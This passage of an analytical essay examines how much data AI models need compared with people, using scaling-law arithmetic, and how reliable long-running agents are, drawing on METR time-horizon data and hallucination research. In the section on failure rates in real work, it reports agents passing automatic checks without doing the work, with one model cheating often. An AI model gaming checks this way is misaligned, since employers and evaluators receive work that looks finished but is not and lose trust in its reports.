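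A fairer test is how much training it takes to add one skill to a model that already has general knowledge. Patel thinks it still takes a great deal. Companies hire hundreds of specialists per skill to write worked examples and grading rules, and reinforcement learning then has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, where a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* offers a reason for the repetition. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information, so if an attempt runs to more than 10,000 tokens, the model gains less than 0.0001 bits per token it writes. Nobody seems to have calculated the ratio between models and people for a single skill, though, and a company that can afford a thousand attempts has little reason to test whether fifty would be enough.

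### What a larger network would save

Larger networks learn more from each token. Patel puts the brain at about 100 trillion synapses and guesses that a frontier model has around 5 trillion weights, so if a synapse does roughly the work of a weight, perhaps people learn from less because their networks are 20 times bigger. He uses a scaling law to argue that this can't be the main reason. Scaling laws, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, describe how training error falls predictably as developers increase a model's size, its data and its computing power. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one in 2022, usually called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

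*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^a + *B*/*D*^b

*L* is the average prediction error, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the error added by having too small a network, and the third is the error added by having too little text. Because the terms are added together, a larger network can shrink the second toward zero but has no effect on the third.

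Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the network 1% larger has to use about 1% less text. That lowers the size penalty by about *a*% and raises the data penalty by about *b*%. At the best split, the two changes cancel out:

*a* × *A*/*N*^a = *b* × *B*/*D*^b

So in a compute-optimal model, the size penalty is *b*/*a* times the data penalty, and together they come to (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*^b. Now let the network become infinitely large. The size penalty disappears, and the developer can cut the text until the data penalty alone equals the old total. If *D*′ is the new amount of text,

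*B*/*D*′^b = (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*^b, and therefore *D*′/*D* = (1 + *b*/*a*)^(−1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.34 and *b* at 0.28, which makes *D*′/*D* about 0.12. An infinitely large network would need about 8.5 times less text, which Patel rounds to 10.

The saving depends somewhat on the constants. In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found problems in the original estimates and refitted the formula. With their exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, the saving is a factor of 7.1.

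It depends much more on where the model starts. Patel's figure is for a compute-optimal model, but companies deliberately train smaller networks on more text, because a small network is cheaper to run. In September, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put frontier models at up to 100 times "overtrained". If this means that a model has read *m* times as much text as would be optimal for its size, its data penalty is smaller by a factor of *m*^b, and the saving from an infinitely large network becomes

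(1 + (*b*/*a*) × *m*^b)^(1/b)

| Constants | Compute-optimal | 10 times overtrained | 100 times overtrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 8.5 | 29 | 140 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 7.1 | 29 | 180 |

For the most heavily overtrained models, then, the limit on how much a larger network can reduce the data needed is a factor of well over 100, rather than 10. With the original constants, it is about 140. A factor of about 16 of that comes from returning to a compute-optimal model, since the developer had used extra text to keep the network small. A network 20 times larger, Patel's estimate for the brain, would cut the data needed by a factor of about 4.5 from the compute-optimal point and about 45 from the most overtrained one.

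Even if models needed 140 to 180 times less data, they would still need roughly 300 to 3,600 times as much as people, by Patel's word count. If the formula is correct, Patel is right that size alone can't close the gap, though by a much smaller margin than a comparison of ten with a million suggests.

### What the formula can't rule out

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 400 models with between 70 million and about 16 billion weights, so applying it to an infinitely large network extrapolates far beyond those sizes. Simply adding the two penalties is also a choice, and *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that small differences in the chosen formula can imply very different assumptions.

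The constants also describe only one way of training, and a better method has a different curve. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its new recipe matches DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the computation. If that saving came equally from a smaller network and less text, the model would have needed about a seventh of the text. In an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible, participants have cut the text needed from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion without adding weights. That 14-fold saving is more than the original formula would allow even if a compute-optimal network were made infinitely large. But the contest started from an old, fairly simple recipe, and frontier companies probably found many of the same improvements long ago.

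Patel infers that people must be on a different scaling curve. They may be, but each new training recipe is also on a different curve, and the formula can't distinguish a fundamentally different kind of learner from ten years of ordinary improvements. If new recipes cut the text needed threefold every year (a hypothetical rate), closing a remaining 1,000-fold gap would take a little over six years.

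Measuring the real rate is difficult because recipes and data improve together. Patel and Han tried to separate them by training small models with each year's public recipe on each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12.0 times more efficient in its use of computing power, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. This supports Patel's suspicion that models have improved mainly because developers found better training text. However, small models have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, so they benefit unusually strongly from careful selection, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han add that many advances in model design don't show up as efficiency at small scale because their purpose is to make large training runs possible.

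Another reader of Patel's essay pointed out that the scaling law describes prediction error, which may not translate smoothly into skill. At some level of error below today's, a model might become much better at learning from a few examples in its context, or need far fewer attempts in reinforcement learning. The scaling law gives no reason to expect such a jump, but it can't rule one out, because it covers only prediction error.

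### Whether the comparison is fair

Some critics think most of the gap comes from comparing an experienced person with an untrained network. They argue that a baby inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which may have served as our pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store a trained brain. Its 3 billion letters need only two bits each, so it holds about 750 megabytes (not the 3 gigabytes he cites), while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied the equivalent of good training settings and goals, such as curiosity, and that the connections that hold knowledge form during life. This answers the claim that people are born with the knowledge that models get from text, but it leaves open whether copying a few of evolution's settings would save models a great deal of data.

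Adults also have decades of experience before anyone tests them. Dubey and colleagues (2018) used a simple platform game to show the effect of this experience. People normally finished the game in under two minutes. When the researchers redrew it so that its objects were no longer recognizable, players took more than 20 minutes, and many resorted to memorizing which moves worked. So a good part of human speed comes from prior knowledge, such as knowing that ladders are for climbing. Patel responds that pretrained models also have years' worth of background knowledge, yet still need far more examples than an educated adult needs to learn a new programming language.

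People also receive much more than words. Patel estimates that sight, sound and the other senses bring a child's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would reduce the gap to a factor of between 100 and 10,000. By another estimate there is no gap, because a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much information through sight as the largest public text collections contain. This assumes that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information a second.

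Patel and Byrnes reply that people who have been blind from birth are just as intelligent as anyone else, so those billions of visual tokens can't be essential. Patel also mentions deaf people, but they are a weaker example, since a deaf child in a signing family gets plenty of language. Deafblind people are better evidence, but they can still move around, handle objects and feel what their actions do, and a text model gets none of this in pretraining. The evidence therefore counts against the volume of sensory data as an explanation, but not against learning through action.

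The usual example of learning through action is driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Patel thinks that even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience, this is at least 1,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have used. One difficulty with this comparison is that the driving network has to fit in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, while the brain has thousands of times as many synapses. By the scaling law, a network that small would need much more data than a large one to drive equally well.

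Byrnes doubts that size explains the difference. If it did, he argues, someone could take a known general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds and watching videos, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He says nobody can do this, although it would be far easier than what the car companies have been doing. A critic replied that there is a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is less experience than a teenager has had in total. But this is a guess about a system nobody has built, and the critic agrees that current methods lack some of the ideas needed to teach a machine to drive the way people learn.

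Charlie O'Neill of Baseten raises a different objection in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*. He accepts Patel's ratio but thinks it measures "the wrong loop". Pretraining uses data very inefficiently, but it happens before the model starts work, so he would compare the finished model with a person within a session. Models can do very well by that measure, as GPT-6 Astra showed on unfamiliar games. O'Neill's measure is the right one for work that fits into a session. The bookkeeper's lessons arrive over a year, however, and a model that has to put them into its weights is again learning inefficiently. So how much Patel's ratio matters depends largely on how much a model can learn through notes and long contexts instead.

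### Attempts to learn from less text

For most of the past decade, companies had little reason to train models on less text, because there was always more on the web. Academic researchers have tried harder to reduce the amount needed. In the BabyLM contests, which began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. A stricter track allows only 10 million.

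The results are better than one would expect from the million-fold figure. Warstadt and colleagues, who organized the first contest, reported that the winning models beat some models trained on trillions of words. However, the tests cover only grammar and basic language understanding, and a model that passes them is still far worse than a 13-year-old at reasoning and conversation. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from easy to hard, but this mostly failed. In the second contest, entries that used more computation generally did better, even though the amount of text was fixed.

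*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) extends that finding by estimating how low the error can go when text is scarce but computing is unlimited. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens, the same as Patel's figure for a human childhood. Repeating the text more often and enlarging the network helped until the network began to memorize the text and got worse on new text. They prevented this with weight decay, a steady pull on every weight toward zero, at about 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. By extrapolation, they estimated that with unlimited network size and an unlimited number of networks, the combination would need 5.17 times less text than their baseline.

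At a human-sized amount of text, known methods and almost unlimited computing reduced the text needed by a factor of about five. When the researchers gave an existing model further training on mathematical text, their methods needed 17.5 times less of it than ordinary training did. That result is more encouraging for learning on the job, which also adds to an existing model, but the ratio still depends on how much text the ordinary method wasted.

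Other researchers use computation to get more from the same text. Yang and colleagues (2025) searched a collection for pairs of related documents, trained a model to write one document from the other, and used it to generate new training text. This method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that a model would get from 20 times as much original text. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on 160 million tokens from simulated grids whose cells change according to hidden rules, then moved on to ordinary text, code and mathematics. The network learned up to 1.6 times faster than one without this initial training, and did better than one first trained on ten times as much web text. This suggests that some of what a network gets from text is just practice at working out a rule from examples.

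Most of these savings require extra computation, and nobody has shown how many of them add up when combined in one large model. Patel and Han consider it an open question how far synthetic text can replace real text. Better text has driven much of the progress in pretraining, so that progress could slow if synthetic text proves a poor substitute.

### Rehearsal in a simulation

Systems that learn a model of their environment and practice in it have reduced the amount of real experience they need by more. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, simulates dozens of moves for every real one. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, learns a model of the game that predicts what each move will lead to and how many points it will bring. Before moving, it samples several possible moves, plays each one forward in this model, and uses most of its remaining simulations on the promising ones. It also goes back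 over old experience with its latest model, so it can learn from the same events again.

Researchers tested it on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play in each. Its median score was 29% above the human benchmark, and it beat that benchmark on 15 of the games. It did worst in games that require long exploration before any points appear. In Private Eye, a detective game with few rewards, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people. This is a bad sign for office work, where useful feedback is also rare, although a language model would start with some knowledge of what the task involves.

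Dreamer 4, a 2025 system, learned to predict what happens in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practiced entirely inside its own predictions. It obtained diamonds, which takes thousands of consecutive actions, without having practiced in the real game. It needed the players' inputs for only 100 of those hours to learn most of how actions affect the game.

Byrnes doesn't think replacing real practice with imagined practice makes an algorithm as efficient as a human. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he would still care about that total if it had needed only 100 real games and imagined the rest. The total also matters to anyone comparing algorithms with brains, because a person who learns a game in an afternoon hasn't had time to imagine millions of games. An employer would care instead about how many real reports a model needs, because those are scarce and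 simulated ones take only computing time.

Patel applies the same idea to language models in his sketch of late 2027, in which a model may rehearse in simulations of its user's work. He suggests in his mid-2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that such "dreaming" could become a fourth way to turn computing power into ability, after pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. If this works, a company could make up for scarce data by buying more computing power. Judging by the scores on Private Eye, the simulation would probably also need to reward the right things along the way, because few jobs keep a running score.

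### What the new pretraining records measure

OpenAI's loss records from late November 2026 may also indicate whether models are learning more from their data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods merely make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss.

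GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a measure of how uncertain a model is about each token, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A score of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens each time. A model that scored about 0.76, equivalent to about 2.1 tokens, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

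Cotra, Denain and a colleague at the evaluator METR fitted two straight lines to the scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

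These records don't show that models have begun to need less data, because they plot scores against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the scores plotted against computing power, and measuring sample efficiency would require plotting them against the number of training tokens. A company can lower the loss with a larger network, more text, better text or a better learning method, and only the last two would mean that the model learns more from each token. The test material is also code from OpenAI's own systems, so putting more code in the training mix could lower the score.

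The sudden change may also have a mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power all at once. On this account, much of the steep part of the line is catching up, and the slope may not last. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although the models are almost three years apart. It also notes that OpenAI tested them on a small amount of material and may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens.

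Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage where Patel finds the worst waste. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's curve, lists this omission among the reasons loss alone can't serve as a limit on AI progress. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and reinforcement learning accounts for most of the difference. The loss records don't show how many attempts that training took.

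Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which loosely limits how many tokens they could have processed. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights used for each token and *D* is the number of tokens. Such a model could therefore have trained on at most about 17 trillion tokens if it uses a trillion weights for each token, or 170 trillion if it uses 100 billion. Outsiders don't know which is closer to the truth. If OpenAI and Anthropic published token counts alongside their losses, anyone could check whether the models of late 2026 learn more from a page of text than GPT-4 did.

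## Whether errors compound, and how reliable agents have become

A model that learned quickly from very little data could still make careless mistakes, and on a long job one mistake may spoil the result. LeCun, who wants to replace language models with world models, turned this worry into a short argument. Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

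(1 − *e*)ⁿ

which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun's posts, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, add that training can make *e* smaller but can't eliminate the problem. He thinks the solution is a model that doesn't write its answer one token after another.

The same formula applies to the steps of an agent's work. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without an error 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds on 90% of 100-step tasks but only 37% of 1,000-step tasks. By this reasoning, developers have to cut the error rate tenfold to keep the same success rate on tasks that are ten times longer.

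### Errors that an agent can repair

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and questions two assumptions behind it, that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

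An agent succeeds far more often if it can fix its own errors. Suppose it errs on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and the agent's success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Programming offers many chances to catch errors, because a failed test shows that something is wrong. The bookkeeper's assistant gets a similar signal when two totals don't match, but none when it uses the wrong closing date.

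Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of the steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, because it finishes all of the easy ones and 13% of the hard ones. A user who knows which tasks are hard can do those herself.

Under the formula, a model that can't repair errors must go wrong on only about one token in 95,000 to get 90% of its 10,000-token answers right. It's hard to see how a model could have solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours if it couldn't correct its mistakes. So LeCun's argument doesn't rule out long, correct work by a language model. Researchers have to measure how often agents leave errors unrepaired in ordinary jobs.

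### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found a version of the compounding argument in data from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at it in half of its attempts. Human working time is used here to measure a task's difficulty, and an agent that succeeds usually needs much less time than a person.

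Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, is the half-life:

success on a task of length *t* = (½)^(*t*/*T*₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the length of task that an agent completes with probability *p*, Ord rearranges the formula:

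*Tₚ* = *T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln ½

In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, Ord's formula predicts 80% success on tasks of about 8.7 hours and 99% success on tasks of about 23 minutes. Kinniment and colleagues also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued and Ord's model were correct, success on 27-hour tasks would rise from 50% to 80% in about six months and reach 99% in almost two years.

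METR's estimates of 80% horizons can be used to check Ord's formula. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists them for six models from late 2025 and early 2026, and the third column of this table adds the formula's predictions.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
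| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

All six models fall short of the prediction, so they fail more often on fairly short tasks than we would expect from their 50% horizons. If the ratios in the table also hold for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, its 80% horizon would be between 2.6 and 6.3 hours.

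These figures are rough. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 could be between about 5 and 61 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take on them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), systematic errors in the human times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more robust, changing by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

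### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

success on a task of length *t* = exp[−(*t*/*s*)^*k*]

Here *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, a *k* of 0.6 gives 80% success at about 4.1 hours and 99% at only 84 seconds. At 54 hours it gives 35% success, compared with 25% if the failure rate were constant.

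The 84-second figure shows how little anyone knows about high reliability. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

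A failure rate that falls over time across a set of tasks also doesn't prove that any agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. Average success on one-hour tasks is 73%. If every task had the same failure rate, that average would imply 8% success on eight-hour tasks. The mixture gives 36%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from tasks with the 16-hour half-life. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that the risk of failure falls over time.

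Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects all curves of the kinds in use. However accurately METR measures average success at each task length, the results can't rule out a failure rate that stays constant or even rises within each task. Zhao therefore looks at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as to succeed once on a two-hour task of the same kind, since both involve two hours of risk. The two-hour success is more likely than the two one-hour successes if the failure rate falls with time, and less likely if it rises.

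In METR's public data, Zhao found no model for which the evidence clearly pointed to a falling risk of failure. In the older of METR's two data releases, it pointed to a rising risk for five leading models. In the newer release, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. Zhao also cites a study by Merlet Echavarría, which found that for an agent to have an even chance of succeeding in all four of four runs, tasks have to be about 2.3 times shorter than for an even chance in one run. With a constant failure rate, they would have to be four times shorter.

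Zhao's test relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that difficult tasks are equally common at every length. METR also never gave an agent the same task at two lengths, so the result could mean that agents become more likely to fail as they go on, or that the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time people need to do them. Researchers could separate these explanations by making short, medium and long versions of the same task and running each many times.

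How long a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. A constant chance of failure per minute of human working time can't produce that pattern.

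METR's runs of GPT-5 suggest that the agent's success depends more on which task it is given than on random slips along the way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with an even chance on every attempt would succeed in all six only 1.6% of the time. Reducing random slips won't help with the tasks the agent always fails.

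### Errors that lead to more errors

Another way to study compounding is to use tasks that are difficult only because they are long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that the models only had to carry out the steps, such as keeping a running total of numbers from a table. Models still failed when the task became long enough. Sinha and colleagues attribute these failures to mistakes in execution, since the tasks required no difficult reasoning.

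They also point out that small gains in accuracy matter more than they appear to. If errors are independent and permanent, an agent with an error rate of *e* per step completes a task of ln ½ / ln(1 − *e*) steps half the time. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. The change from 99% to 99.5% would barely show up on a short test, although it doubles the length of task the agent can finish.

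But the errors were not independent, because models became more likely to make a mistake when their context contained mistakes from earlier steps. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It probably occurs because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same manner, so the model follows a transcript full of errors with more errors. Self-conditioning makes long tasks harder than LeCun's formula suggests. Long contexts alone didn't account for the effect, and larger models of the same kind had it too.

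Letting models reason before each answer reduced self-conditioning and allowed them to carry out much longer tasks in one go. Developers have already made this change of method in all the leading models. Later results fit this account. Kwa and colleagues attributed longer time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. In ByteDance's EdgeBench experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 kept gaining points through twelve hours of work, which would be surprising if its early mistakes had steadily made the later work worse. Neither result measures self-conditioning directly, so it may still harm performance somewhat in long sessions. Developers can also have a fresh copy of the model check the work, since its context won't contain the first copy's errors.

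### Why models state falsehoods

Some errors would occur even in a single-step task. A model may invent a court case or a birthday and state it as confidently as a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these inventions to pretraining and to the way developers score models afterward.

A language model's factual errors can have a statistical source. Anyone could use a model that wrote only true statements about birthdays to sort true birthdays from false ones, by checking whether the model gives a statement a reasonable probability. Writing only true statements is therefore at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Birthdays follow no rule, so if one never appeared in the training text, no learning method can work out which of the 365 dates is right. A model that has to give a date anyway will usually be wrong.

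*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) turned this idea into a theorem about how often models must invent facts. For facts that follow no rule, the rate of invented statements must be at least close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text, because that share indicates how many others never appear at all. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should invent roughly 20% of the birthdays it states, even if the text contains no errors.

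The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements are true. It also assumes that the model writes text according to those probabilities. A finished assistant can instead look the birthday up or say that it doesn't know, and a system that always declined to answer would never invent anything. Kalai and Vempala also mention a simpler argument, that any model that gives every possible text some probability will sometimes write a false one. That is true, but the false ones could be as rare as one in a trillion answers.

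So the theorem explains why pretraining produces inventions, and Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation for why they survive further training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a one in 365 chance of being right then scores better on average than "I don't know." If a wrong answer instead cost *c* points, a model with a chance *p* of being right would gain by answering only when

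*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want developers to score the main benchmarks this way. They think adding a few hallucination tests would achieve little while all the other tests still reward guessing. GPT-5 made up answers to obscure questions far more often than Anthropic's models did, which suggests that the rate of made-up answers depends heavily on such choices.

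In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) extends the idea of a limit to all tasks, arguing that each has a reliability ceiling no model can exceed because the context never fully determines the right output. More context can raise the ceiling, but the task's ambiguity still keeps it below perfect reliability. In the bookkeeper's first request, the context didn't include the date her client closes its books, so no model of any size could have reliably chosen the 25th. A note with the date raises the ceiling. This limit explains why memory matters for reliability, but it applies equally to a person who hasn't been told the date.

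Coveney and Succi (2025) are more pessimistic. In *The wall confronting large language models*, they argue that scaling laws make it intractable to raise models' reliability to the standard that science requires. For example, if errors fell with the tenth root of computing power (an invented exponent), a tenfold reduction would take ten billion times as much computing. But a scaling law describes one method of training, and developers kept changing the method. METR's longest 50% time horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to about 27 hours in November 2026. In Ord's original model, that is a 27-fold fall in the failure rate per minute of human work. The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but computing power grew far less than the 200 trillion times that a tenth-root law would require.

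### Failure rates in real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and an automatic check, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. The November report added tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

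Automatic checks can also make agents look more reliable than they are. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the agent had passed the check without doing the work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its 50% horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. Cheating is worse for an employer than an ordinary failure because the work looks finished.

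AI companies have begun to publish success rates for their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares figures from OpenAI and Google with a METR-style estimate that the best models have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which is therefore about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which is about 9 minutes. However, the estimate he criticizes is an extrapolation, and METR's own November measurement reached 27 hours only at 50% success. If the best models' 80% horizon on METR's tasks is between 2.6 and 6.3 hours, the gap is still very large, at 13 to 32 times OpenAI's figure.

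The OpenAI report behind these figures, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If the failure rate were constant, an agent with that record would reach 80% on tasks of roughly 50 minutes. Naam's figure is about 12 minutes, so shortening the task helps less than Ord's model predicts. The agents' success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. As in METR's runs of GPT-5, the kind of task seems to matter at least as much as its length. One objection to Naam's comparison is that some of the tasks people give agents are impossible, and a few of these would make 80% success hard to reach at any length, even for an agent that made no mistakes.

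### Measuring reliability separately

The bookkeeper can't tell from a success rate how much checking she has to do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), researchers at Princeton borrow four measures from fields such as aviation, where failures can kill people.

*Consistency* means that an agent behaves the same way each time it repeats a task under identical conditions. A common measure is the chance that it succeeds in all of several attempts. Two agents with the same average score can differ on this measure. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt, it will succeed in all of five attempts on about 59% of tasks. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth will do so on 90% of tasks.

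*Robustness* is how well an agent performs when conditions change, for example when the client sends its figures in a new format. A robust agent gets slightly worse instead of failing completely.

*Predictability* is whether a system can recognize when it is likely to fail. Without a warning, the bookkeeper has to check all twenty reports to find the one with an error. If the assistant marks two as doubtful and the bad report is almost always one of them, she checks only those two, which cuts her workload by 90% even though the assistant makes as many errors as before. Scoring that rewards a system for admitting it doesn't know should also help here.

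*Safety* is about how severe the consequences are when the agent fails. A success rate counts a misspelled name in a report the same as a payment to the wrong account.

The Princeton researchers argue that improving an agent's ability doesn't automatically improve its reliability, so developers have to test the two separately. Whether reliability has risen more slowly than ability depends on the measure, but on METR's tasks it has kept pace. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, and METR still describes the two trends as very similar. The 80% horizon remains four to ten times shorter, so it reaches a given length two to three doublings after the 50% horizon does, or about eight months to a year later at the latest rate. If that ratio stays steady, models keep getting more reliable at tasks of any given length, but there are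 always longer tasks on which they succeed only half the time.

The steady trend gives some support to the view that ordinary engineering can improve reliability, since nobody had to invent a separate method for reliability to sustain it. But an 80% success rate is far below what most employers would accept without checking the work, and METR's data provide very little evidence about 99% reliability. Outside METR's tasks, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted.

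### How reliable people are

People also fail at long tasks. In METR's original data, the skilled people who attempted the tasks succeeded at about half of those that take 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. If their failure rate were constant, their success rate would halve every 1.5 hours and fall to 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, which understates the difference. He suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also mentions a less interesting explanation, that the data mix people of different ability, which would flatten the curve in the same way as a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

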